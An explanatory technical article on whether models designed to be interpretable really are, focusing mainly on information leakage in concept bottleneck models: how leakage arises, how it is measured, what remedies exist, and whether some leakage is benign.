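# Interpretability gains that shrank or vanished under stricter tests: concept bottlenecks, SoLU, prototypes and attention

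## What is claimed when a model is called more interpretable

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because designers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Much of the field tries to explain finished networks. Another line of work changes the network itself, in the hope of making it easier to understand.

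Researchers presented, or came to treat, four families of model as easier to interpret than the usual alternatives: concept bottleneck models, language models with softmax linear units (SoLU), prototype networks, and models that use attention. Later tests weakened these claims.

### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network receives an image or a sentence as a list of numbers, and each layer uses arithmetic to turn the list it receives into a new one. The parameters are the numbers that training has fixed, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for.

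A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Elhage and colleagues use the word more strictly, only for layers where something in the arithmetic makes individual positions special, such as a nonlinear function applied to each position separately. The whole list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each entry, called the latent space. One image classifier discussed below turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of a few hundred numbers. That network treats patches from two photographs as similar when their vectors are close together.

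A feature is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept, such as "this word is a colour". According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour where the concept matters. If every feature has its own neuron, a person can read the network one neuron at a time. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

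The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The features then interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if most of them are absent from most inputs. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool based on this hypothesis, is a second network trained on a model's activations to rewrite them as a few active features from a large dictionary.

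### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

An SAE is a post-hoc method because it adds an explanation after training, without changing the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?") from transparency ("how does the model work?"), but acknowledges that the line between them is not sharp.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a usable test for whether a method is interpretable by design or post hoc. A model is interpretable by design if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations, is post hoc because the model runs exactly the same without it. A layer of named concepts that every prediction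 has to pass through is interpretable by design.

The case for building readable models is strong on its face. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that people should use interpretable models in the first place. Post-hoc methods mostly approximate the model, and their explanations can be wrong wherever the approximation is. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces a model's activations only with some error. If the explanation is the model's own computation, this source of error should not arise.

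Gao and colleagues' test shows that the readable part affects the output, but not that the part means what its label suggests or that nothing else affects the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified, by the same standards that apply to post-hoc explanations.

### Faithful and plausible

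That advice rests on a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

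Showing that explanations help people does not show that they are faithful to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the right answers more and do better at their task. The explanations are useful even though all of them are false. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because they would need to know already how the model reached its answer, and then they would not need the explanation.

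The remaining evidence is indirect. For example, a researcher can erase the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. Such checks rest on differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that their results can vary with the task and the model.

Plausibility still has value, because a faithful account that nobody can follow doesn't help anyone understand the model. To deserve to be called more interpretable, a design has to provide an account that is both true of the model and intelligible to a person.

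### Four families and their promises

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea of a network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) for knee x-rays, one part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for concepts such as bone spurs, and another part, f, turns the scores into an arthritis grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The promise was that a doctor could read the scores as the model's reasons and could intervene by replacing a predicted score with her own to see how the grade changes. Leakage, meaning information in a concept's predicted value beyond what its true value carries, would make the scores unreliable as reasons.

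SoLU is a change to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Elhage and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in some of its layers with x · softmax(x), which lets large activations suppress small ones. In most experiments they also added a layer norm, an operation that subtracts a vector's mean and rescales it to a standard size. They claimed that these changes produce a larger share of neurons whose meaning a person can quickly name, with little or no loss in performance.

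*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds and cars by comparing each new image with stored pieces of training images, called prototypes, and adding up the similarity scores. Its explanations take the form "this patch looks like that prototype", and Chen and colleagues stressed that the network really uses these comparisons to classify. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but no architecture can guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful, which has to be tested empirically.

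Attention's readability was a by-product. An attention weight is the share each input position gets when a model averages the positions' internal vectors. The weights αₜ add up to one, and the model passes on the sum of αₜhₜ, where hₜ is the vector at position t. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) offered the weights as an "intuitive way to inspect" which source words go with which translated words, such as English "Area" with French "zone". Later work also took a large weight as a sign that the word was responsible for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found this interpretation, often implicit, across the literature on language processing.

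### The gain, and how it misleads

"More interpretable" is a comparison, so it has two sides. The interpretability gain is the difference in some measure of interpretability, m, between a modified model and a comparable unmodified one:

gain = m(modified model) − m(matched baseline)

A matched baseline is a comparison model or method that differs only in the change being tested. For example, Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with a standard model trained without the concepts. They fitted linear probes to the standard model to measure how well the same concepts could be read from it. If m is concept accuracy, the gain is the bottleneck's score minus the probes' score.

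Choosing m is harder than doing the subtraction. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that interpretability has no measurable definition that holds across tasks. Researchers who work on concept models therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for human understanding: how accurate the labels are, how accurate the concepts are, and whether the labels improve as people supply more correct concept values. For some designs, nobody chose an m. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's accuracy with that of an ordinary counterpart, but they did not quantify the interpretability of its units because the available set of labelled visual concepts did not suit bird species. Instead, they pointed to the similarity between the network's reasoning and a person's. This was common practice in computer vision, where researchers often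 argued for a method's interpretability from a few example explanations, as Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) observe in *HIVE*.

Even with an m in hand, a large gain can mislead in three ways.

Displaced complexity is a failure in which the parts that were hard to understand move to somewhere in the model that the measure does not cover. Suppose m counts the readable neurons in one layer. A redesign might make more of those neurons readable by shifting the hard-to-read computation to the next layer. The gain would be real for the first layer, but the model as a whole would be no easier to understand, and perhaps harder.

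In a proxy mismatch, the measured quantity does not track what people take it to mean. ProtoPNet's similarity scores reflect distances in latent space, but readers take them to show visible resemblance. Readers likewise take attention weights, which are shares in an average, as measures of importance. Even if the measurement is made in the right place, collecting more of the same scores will never reveal the mismatch. That requires a different kind of evidence, such as people's own judgments of resemblance.

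A gain in interpretability can look larger than it is when researchers don't measure a baseline. Suppose people can name a meaning for 50 of 100 neurons in a redesigned network. If the figure for an ordinary network is 45, the gain is only 5, but readers who aren't told this may assume the ordinary figure is near zero. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the standing weaknesses of their field, and say researchers tend to skip comparisons such as those with random activations, individual neurons, and methods that use only a model's behaviour.

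### Promises that a test could refute

As a slogan, "more interpretable" escapes all three objections because no evidence could count against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability claims must be open to disproof, with clear criteria for success or failure. Jain and Wallace set such criteria for attention before they ran any experiment. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The other promises can also be stated as testable predictions.

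| Family | The promise as a refutable sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck models | The label prediction draws on the named concepts and on nothing else in the input. | The predicted concept values carry information about the label that the true values lack. |
| SoLU | A SoLU model has more neurons that a person can name than a matched ordinary model, and its other features are no harder to find. | The count does not rise, or it rises while other features become harder to find. |
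| ProtoPNet | When the network gives a patch and a prototype a high similarity score, people also see them as alike. | People see no resemblance in many high-scoring pairs. |
| Attention weights | Had the model put its weight on different words, its prediction would have changed. | Very different weights yield the same prediction. |

The SoLU sentence is a stronger claim than the one Elhage and colleagues made. They claimed more readable neurons with little loss in performance. The sentence adds a clause about other features because a model can have more readable neurons without being easier to understand as a whole.

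Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some input, because an explanation that people can understand is an approximation and so leaves something out. A single counterexample therefore shows little more than that a method is not always faithful. They call instead for assessing how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

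## How to tell whether a concept layer carries more than its concepts

A concept bottleneck model can get every concept right and still pass extra information about the label through its concept layer, so its scores will not reveal this leakage. Whether a model leaks depends mostly on how designers train its two halves and on the form in which the concepts pass between them.

### Training the two halves

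In the prediction f(g(x)), the concept encoder g maps the input x to concept scores ĉ, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label. Each training example contains the input x, the true concept values c and the true label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on these examples.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict c from x, and the label predictor separately learns to predict y from the true values c. The label predictor first receives the encoder's scores when the finished model runs. In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores instead of the true values. In joint training, both halves learn at once, and the training procedure minimises a single sum:

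label error + λ · concept error

The number λ sets how much the concepts count in training. At λ = 0, nothing in training makes the scores match the concepts they are named after, so the model is an ordinary network.

The concepts can also be soft or hard. A soft concept is a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the concept is present. A hard concept is that number rounded to 0 or 1.

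### How a correct score can carry too much

Suppose a task has four equally likely classes and one yes-or-no concept, which is present in only two of the classes. The encoder gives every image in a class the same score.

| Class | True concept | Score | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every rounded score matches the truth, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded scores also identify the class.

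Information theory measures the excess in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. Here it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions pick out one class of four. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. The true concept narrows four classes to two, so I(c; y) = 1 bit. The score leaves only one class, so I(ĉ; y) = 2 bits. The extra bit is leakage, and it means a label predictor can always be right from the score, compared with at most half the time from the true concept.

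A person reads a score of 0.3 as a sign that the concept is probably absent, but the label predictor can use it as a code for class B. More concept training does not necessarily remove the code, because scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99 have a much lower concept error and still carry 2 bits.

Joint training rewards codes like this, because telling A from B lowers the label error and adds little to the concept error. But an encoder can leak extra information even when training doesn't reward it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain that a soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Inputs at different distances get different scores, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data, even if that part is unrelated to the concept.

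Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrated this with a small example. They drew points from four clusters at different heights. The concept is true of the upper two clusters, and the label alternates from each cluster to the next one up, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. The encoder's score rises roughly with height, which keeps the clusters in order. A simple classifier got 86% of the labels right from the soft scores, but only 50%, which is chance, from the hard ones.

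### The first findings: knees, birds and digits

Researchers noticed the problem within a year of the revival of concept bottleneck models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a model with a single concept should predict the label poorly, since one concept rarely determines it. They used the knee x-rays and ten clinical concepts from Koh and colleagues' work and trained a separate model for each concept. They compared each model with a concept oracle, a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept.

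The oracle's typical error on the arthritis grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had much lower errors, from 0.44 to 0.50. Joint training reached 0.42 with all ten concepts, so cutting the bottleneck to one concept raised the error only slightly. The single score in the joint models therefore carried much more information than the concept itself.

The independent and sequential models stayed close to the oracle, but the sequential model's error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. These results do not fully support Margeloiu and colleagues' conclusion that the two models had no incentive to leak.

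Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that sequential training does leak information. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was therefore 0 for every image, so a label predictor using the true values could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%. The sequentially trained model got 69% right.

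The layout of the data caused this. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. In their own version of the test, Lockhart and colleagues got 67% with soft concepts and 51% with hard ones, which supports the view that the extra information was in the unrounded part of the scores.

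In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested a more common situation, an incomplete list of concepts. They generated data with three independent concepts and made the label true whenever at least two of the three held. Then they gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, while the joint model scored 0.999. Each of the joint model's two concept scores also partly predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept did not fix this, because the unit did not reliably represent that concept.

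Margeloiu and colleagues also examined where in a photograph the concept scores come from. They applied saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to 11,788 bird photographs. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, including a case where the bill did not need to be visible for a model to predict its length.

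The saliency maps are weaker evidence than the knee result, and they concern a different fault. They also missed their targets in independently trained models, whose encoders are trained without the label. This is probably because every training image of a species in the bird data has the same concept values, so an encoder can recognise the species from its general look and infer the leg colour. The leg-colour score is then based on the wrong features, but it need not contain any information beyond the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues also acknowledged that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

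### Two ways to put a number on leakage

An oracle comparison detects leakage only when the label predictor uses it. Two papers from 2025 instead measure the information in the scores directly.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

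This is the arithmetic of the four-class example, divided by the total uncertainty about the label. The example gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

The subtraction matters because real concepts overlap. A bird with black wings may well have a black tail, and a model that reflects this is not leaking. Suppose the four-class example has a second concept, which B and D have and A and C lack, and the encoder predicts it perfectly with 0s and 1s. The two true concepts share no information, but the first concept's score identifies the class and therefore reveals the second concept too. The two predicted values share 1 bit, and ICL is 1/√(2 · 1), or about 0.71.

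(Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper prints a different inequality for inter-concept leakage, under which a score would have to share more information with a concept than the concept contains. No variable can do that, so the definition to use is the one above.)

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use one quantity for the whole concept layer:

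I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the information the scores ĉ add about the label when all the true concept values c are already known. To estimate it, a researcher trains one classifier to predict the label from c and another from both c and ĉ. Each classifier's average −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the entropy that remains in the label. The leakage is the first estimate minus the second. In the four-class example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label and the score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

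The two measures can disagree. Once the example has its second concept, the true values determine the class, so H(y | c) is 0 and Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0 whatever the scores contain. CTL for the first concept is still 0.5. Their conditional measure detects only information that the concept set as a whole lacks, while CTL also detects information that has moved from one concept's score into another's. The measures can also disagree on real data such as the bird photographs, where label predictors that Parisini and colleagues trained on the true concepts reached 100% accuracy. The conditional measure would stay near zero there however much the scores mixed information about different concepts.

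CTL has the opposite gap. Suppose the encoder rounds its scores to hard concepts but wrongly marks every image of class B as having the concept. The hard value carries 0.81 bits about the label, less than the true concept's 1 bit, so CTL is 0. But the mistake separates A from B, which the true concept cannot do, and the conditional measure gives 0.5 bits. An encoder's errors can therefore leak information even with rounded scores, and a measure that subtracts lost information from gained information can miss the leak.

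Parisini and colleagues have the better evidence that their scores, CTL and ICL, are worth computing. They picked pairs of models with nearly the same concept and label accuracy but different leakage. In one pair, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both models got every concept and every label right. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have changed nothing, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also well above zero for models with hard concepts and independent training, which should score zero.

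Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, but they depended on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most dependable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information can't be negative. On real data, where the true leakage is unknown, a surprising value may therefore reflect the classifier more than the concept model.

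### A low score does not show that the concepts are used

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four model designs that sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types. The models had the 12 concepts that an annotator might list after seeing the training robots, which leave out some of the foot shapes in the test set.

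| Design | What it passes to the label predictor | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | One value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | A vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) | A vector per concept, with uncertainty | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | An encoding of the image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

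The figures come from a single training run of each design, so the order of the first three may not hold up. ECBM's leakage score, in the last row, is the best of the four for a reason other than luck. Until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label. This also makes its concepts the worst explanation of the label among the four designs.

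Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, got a different result by testing a different part of the model. They measured how much its internal representation reveals about facts that are not on its concept list. On images of 3D shapes, the representation reduced uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, beyond what the concepts already implied, by 47% for ECBM, 46% for an ordinary network and 18% for a standard CBM. This is the displaced complexity described earlier, in which the concept scores are clean and the unexplained part of the computation runs alongside them.

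The CEM row also needs care because a CEM's label predictor takes vectors as input. Parisini and colleagues warn that leakage scores computed on a CEM's concept probabilities do not indicate how interpretable the model is.

The row for the standard CBM can mislead in the other direction. Its scores carry some extra information, but its label predictor was trained on true concept values and so could not learn to use it. Skirzyński and colleagues check for such use by replacing each selected concept score with the model's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The model's answer for each concept stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from something else. On the robots that the procedure selected, the standard CBM lost no accuracy. The CEM and ProbCBM each lost about 18 percentage points, and ECBM, which has to switch from the image to the concepts, lost 6.

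Rounding also removes real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a leg hidden behind a branch, which may legitimately help the label predictor. The loss from rounding is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much the model relies on leakage.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to pass on only hard concepts. In the four-class example, rounding merges A with B and C with D, which removes the second bit. But rounding also discards the uncertainty that soft scores express. Lockhart and colleagues built a second set of clusters in which the concept is impossible to determine for one label and clear for the other, so uncertainty about the concept is itself good evidence about the label. Accuracy on these clusters was 99.7% with soft concepts and 52% with hard ones.

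One proposed compromise is to run the encoder many times, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off, round each output, and pass on the average. Accuracy rose to 95% on the second set of clusters and stayed at 50% on the first, where anything higher would have meant leakage. Because the average is again a soft number, a designer who uses this method on new data should repeat the leakage checks.

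Leakage scores also can't show whether the concepts mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of digit images at random, called each cut a concept, and tested how well 100 of these meaningless concepts predict whether a digit is odd or even. The true 0/1 values gave 78% accuracy, and the soft scores gave 92%. Only the 14-point difference counts as leakage. The rest comes from the true values of the meaningless concepts, so a model that uses hard concepts can be free of leakage and still explain nothing.

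Independent training changes the other half of the model, the label predictor, which sees only true concept values during training and so cannot learn to read extra information coded in the predicted scores. With all ten knee concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues measured an error of 0.44 for independent training, against 0.42 for joint training. With one concept the gap was much wider, at 0.58 to 0.79 against 0.44 to 0.50. The concept could never have justified most of that lost accuracy. Whether a user should give it up is a separate question, and some researchers argue that a model with an incomplete concept list needs some leakage. Independent training does not remove the extra information from the scores themselves, so Parisini and colleagues combine it with hard concepts when they want a leak-free model for comparison.

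A designer who wants to keep joint training can raise λ. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage falls as λ rises but levels off above zero. If λ is too high, training puts too little weight on predicting the label. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five training runs passed 90% label accuracy at λ = 10 and above. On another, leakage rose again at high λ.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in the training objective. It requires each score to predict its concept and never requires the score to contain nothing else. They add that requirement as a penalty. If zⱼ is the internal value for concept j, the penalty pushes down I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that zⱼ holds about the input beyond the concept. This is an information bottleneck, a limit on how much about the input may pass through. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

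log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts. The third measures how far the encoder's value for this input is from a value that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it amounts to the squared distance from a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the four-class example, A and B would both move towards −3. The method also adds random noise to every value, which makes small remaining differences harder to use.

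The table compares a standard CBM with one trained using the strongest penalty that Almudévar and colleagues tried. "Hidden information" is the average percentage by which the representation reduces uncertainty about facts that matter for the label but are not on the concept list.

| Images | Hidden information | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved by a robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
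| Simple 3D shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 96.3 → 95.8 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 98.1 → 97.6 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the penalty worked as intended and showed that the concepts carried little information about the label. Nearly all of the standard model's accuracy had come from other information. On photographs, the penalty lowered label accuracy by at most three or four points and removed less of this extra information. On CIFAR-10 it removed almost none, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains hard on varied images.

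With the weakest penalty on the 3D shapes, measured hidden information fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. The concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so extra information about the label was still getting through. The measure did not detect it because it covers only the colours of the floor and walls, and the label is the shape of the object.

### The order in which to run the checks

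The easiest checks come first because their results determine how to interpret the more demanding ones. All of the checks require high concept accuracy, but high accuracy doesn't show whether there is leakage.

1. Trace what the label predictor receives. If the label can draw on the image by another route, as in ECBM, a leakage score for the concept values does not describe the model's reasoning. If the label predictor receives vectors, those are what needs measuring.

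2. Train label predictors on the true concept values alone, first a linear one and then more flexible ones. The best accuracy is the ceiling that the concepts can justify. If only a flexible predictor reaches it, a linear one will encourage leakage, as Parisini and colleagues found in 7 of 9 comparisons. If none does well, the concept list is incomplete, and incomplete lists led to more leakage in 14 of 15. When no further concepts are available, they advise concluding that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

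3. Compare the finished model's label accuracy with that ceiling. A model that clearly beats it is using something besides the concepts. A model at or below it may still leak, and when the ceiling is near 100%, as with the birds, this check can find nothing.

4. Feed the model its own rounded answers. A drop in accuracy shows that the label predictor relies on the unrounded part of the scores, or on whatever else the replacement removes. This takes no new training and no estimate of information.

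5. Compute CTL and ICL on test images for each concept separately, because leakage can concentrate in a few of them. Use several training runs, and include an independently trained model with hard concepts to show what zero looks like on the same data. If the concept list is incomplete, add the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues, which can also pick up leakage through an encoder's mistakes.

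6. Apply a remedy only after these results are in, and then repeat the checks from the third onwards. The 3D shapes show why the repeat should include plain label accuracy: the leakage figure had almost vanished while the model was still scoring 70 points above what its concepts could support.

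## How to judge whether leakage does harm

A model that scores far higher than its concepts alone would allow is leaking. The leakage also makes it more accurate, and researchers disagree about whether its users are worse off. That depends largely on whether users want to correct the model or understand its predictions.

### The case against leakage

Most objections to leakage concern interventions. Almudévar and colleagues point out that replacing a predicted concept value with the true one also changes whatever else that value encoded. In the four-class example, images of class A score 0.1 and those of class B score 0.3. Suppose a person sees that the concept is absent from a class B image, as the model predicted, and enters 0. A label predictor whose cut-offs lie halfway between neighbouring scores would then assign the image to class A. Entering the true value for every image would lower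 accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though the model had predicted every concept correctly.

Critics also object that the displayed concepts no longer account for the prediction. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. In training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in its tumour-grade score. A clinician who reads the grade then can't see what the recommendation was based on. If she corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

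Finally, the hidden information may be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage, accepts this worry as legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect all kinds of neural networks. They do, but people choose concept models partly to spot shortcuts, and a leak takes that advantage away.

### Incomplete lists and benign leakage

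Espinosa Zarlenga's defence starts from whether the concept list is complete. A list is complete if the image adds almost nothing about the label once the concepts are known, or I(y; x | c) ≈ 0. A list for classifying animals is incomplete if it omits "scales", because a model needs that concept to recognise reptiles. Complete lists are rare because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists generated by language models don't solve the problem, as networks built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones.

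If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer has to accept either leakage or lower accuracy. Parisini and colleagues would give up on concept models for such a task, while Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the leakage and control it.

The proposal is easiest to follow for a hybrid model, which passes the label predictor a set of unnamed activations, r, alongside the concept scores ĉ. Such an unnamed route around the concepts is a side channel. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

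Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localization: I(y; ĉᵢ | r, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except concept i". Sufficiency requires the side channel to hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the listed concepts. Localization requires each concept's score to add as much information about the label to the label predictor's other inputs as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the side channel held a second copy of the wing colour, the wing-colour score would add no information, and correcting it might not change the predicted label.

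Suppose the second concept in the four-class example, which is true of classes B and D, is missing from the list. The table lists two side channels that could make up for the missing concept.

| Class | Listed concept | Missing concept | Separate side channel | Mixed side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The separate side channel stores the missing concept. If the encoder wrongly marks the listed concept as present in an image of class A, the label predictor receives 1 for the listed concept and 0 from the side channel, and outputs C. When a person corrects the listed concept to 0, the predictor receives 0 and 0 and outputs A. The leak supplies the missing information, and the intervention still works.

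To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label error under full interventions. For each training image, the procedure replaces every predicted concept with its true value, leaves the side channel as it is, and penalises the model if the label is wrong. With the best possible label predictor, this error equals

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

The data determine H(y | c), so training can lower the error only by raising I(y; r | c), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this term outweighs everything else.

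The derivation assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this condition holds because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. Training keeps placing the true value of each concept in the same position, so it is simpler for the network to read the value there than to encode it again elsewhere.

### Two hundred birds and 22 concepts

The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 112 concepts in 28 groups such as wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the groups, which left 22 concepts, and compared an independently trained model with a hybrid with 500 unnamed activations.

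The hybrid, trained with the full-intervention loss, got the species right 73.31% of the time, against 47.61% for the independent model. Its concept scores were about as good, with an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. The hybrid's accuracy also rose as true concept values replaced predicted ones, and after several corrections it passed the independent model's accuracy with all 22 concepts corrected.

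Without the new loss, large hybrids and some other leaky designs barely responded to corrections on this task. The same designs did respond when they had all 112 concepts, though less than the independent model. Incomplete concept lists therefore seem to make leaky models unresponsive, and the new loss largely fixes the problem.

It did not do so everywhere. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, some designs store the leaked information in the concept scores, where a correction overwrites it. Even with the loss, these models became less accurate as concepts were corrected. On scene photographs with only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the side channel's neurons at random during training to stop the models from memorising the images.

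The position paper then tests whether the hybrid uses concepts as a leak-free model does. Both label predictors are linear, so each assigns every input a weight for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights the two models had in common. The average overlap was 4.31, almost the same as the 4.45 between two independent models trained from different random starting points. For a hybrid trained without the loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Picking five inputs at random from the hybrid's 522 would give an overlap of about 0.05.

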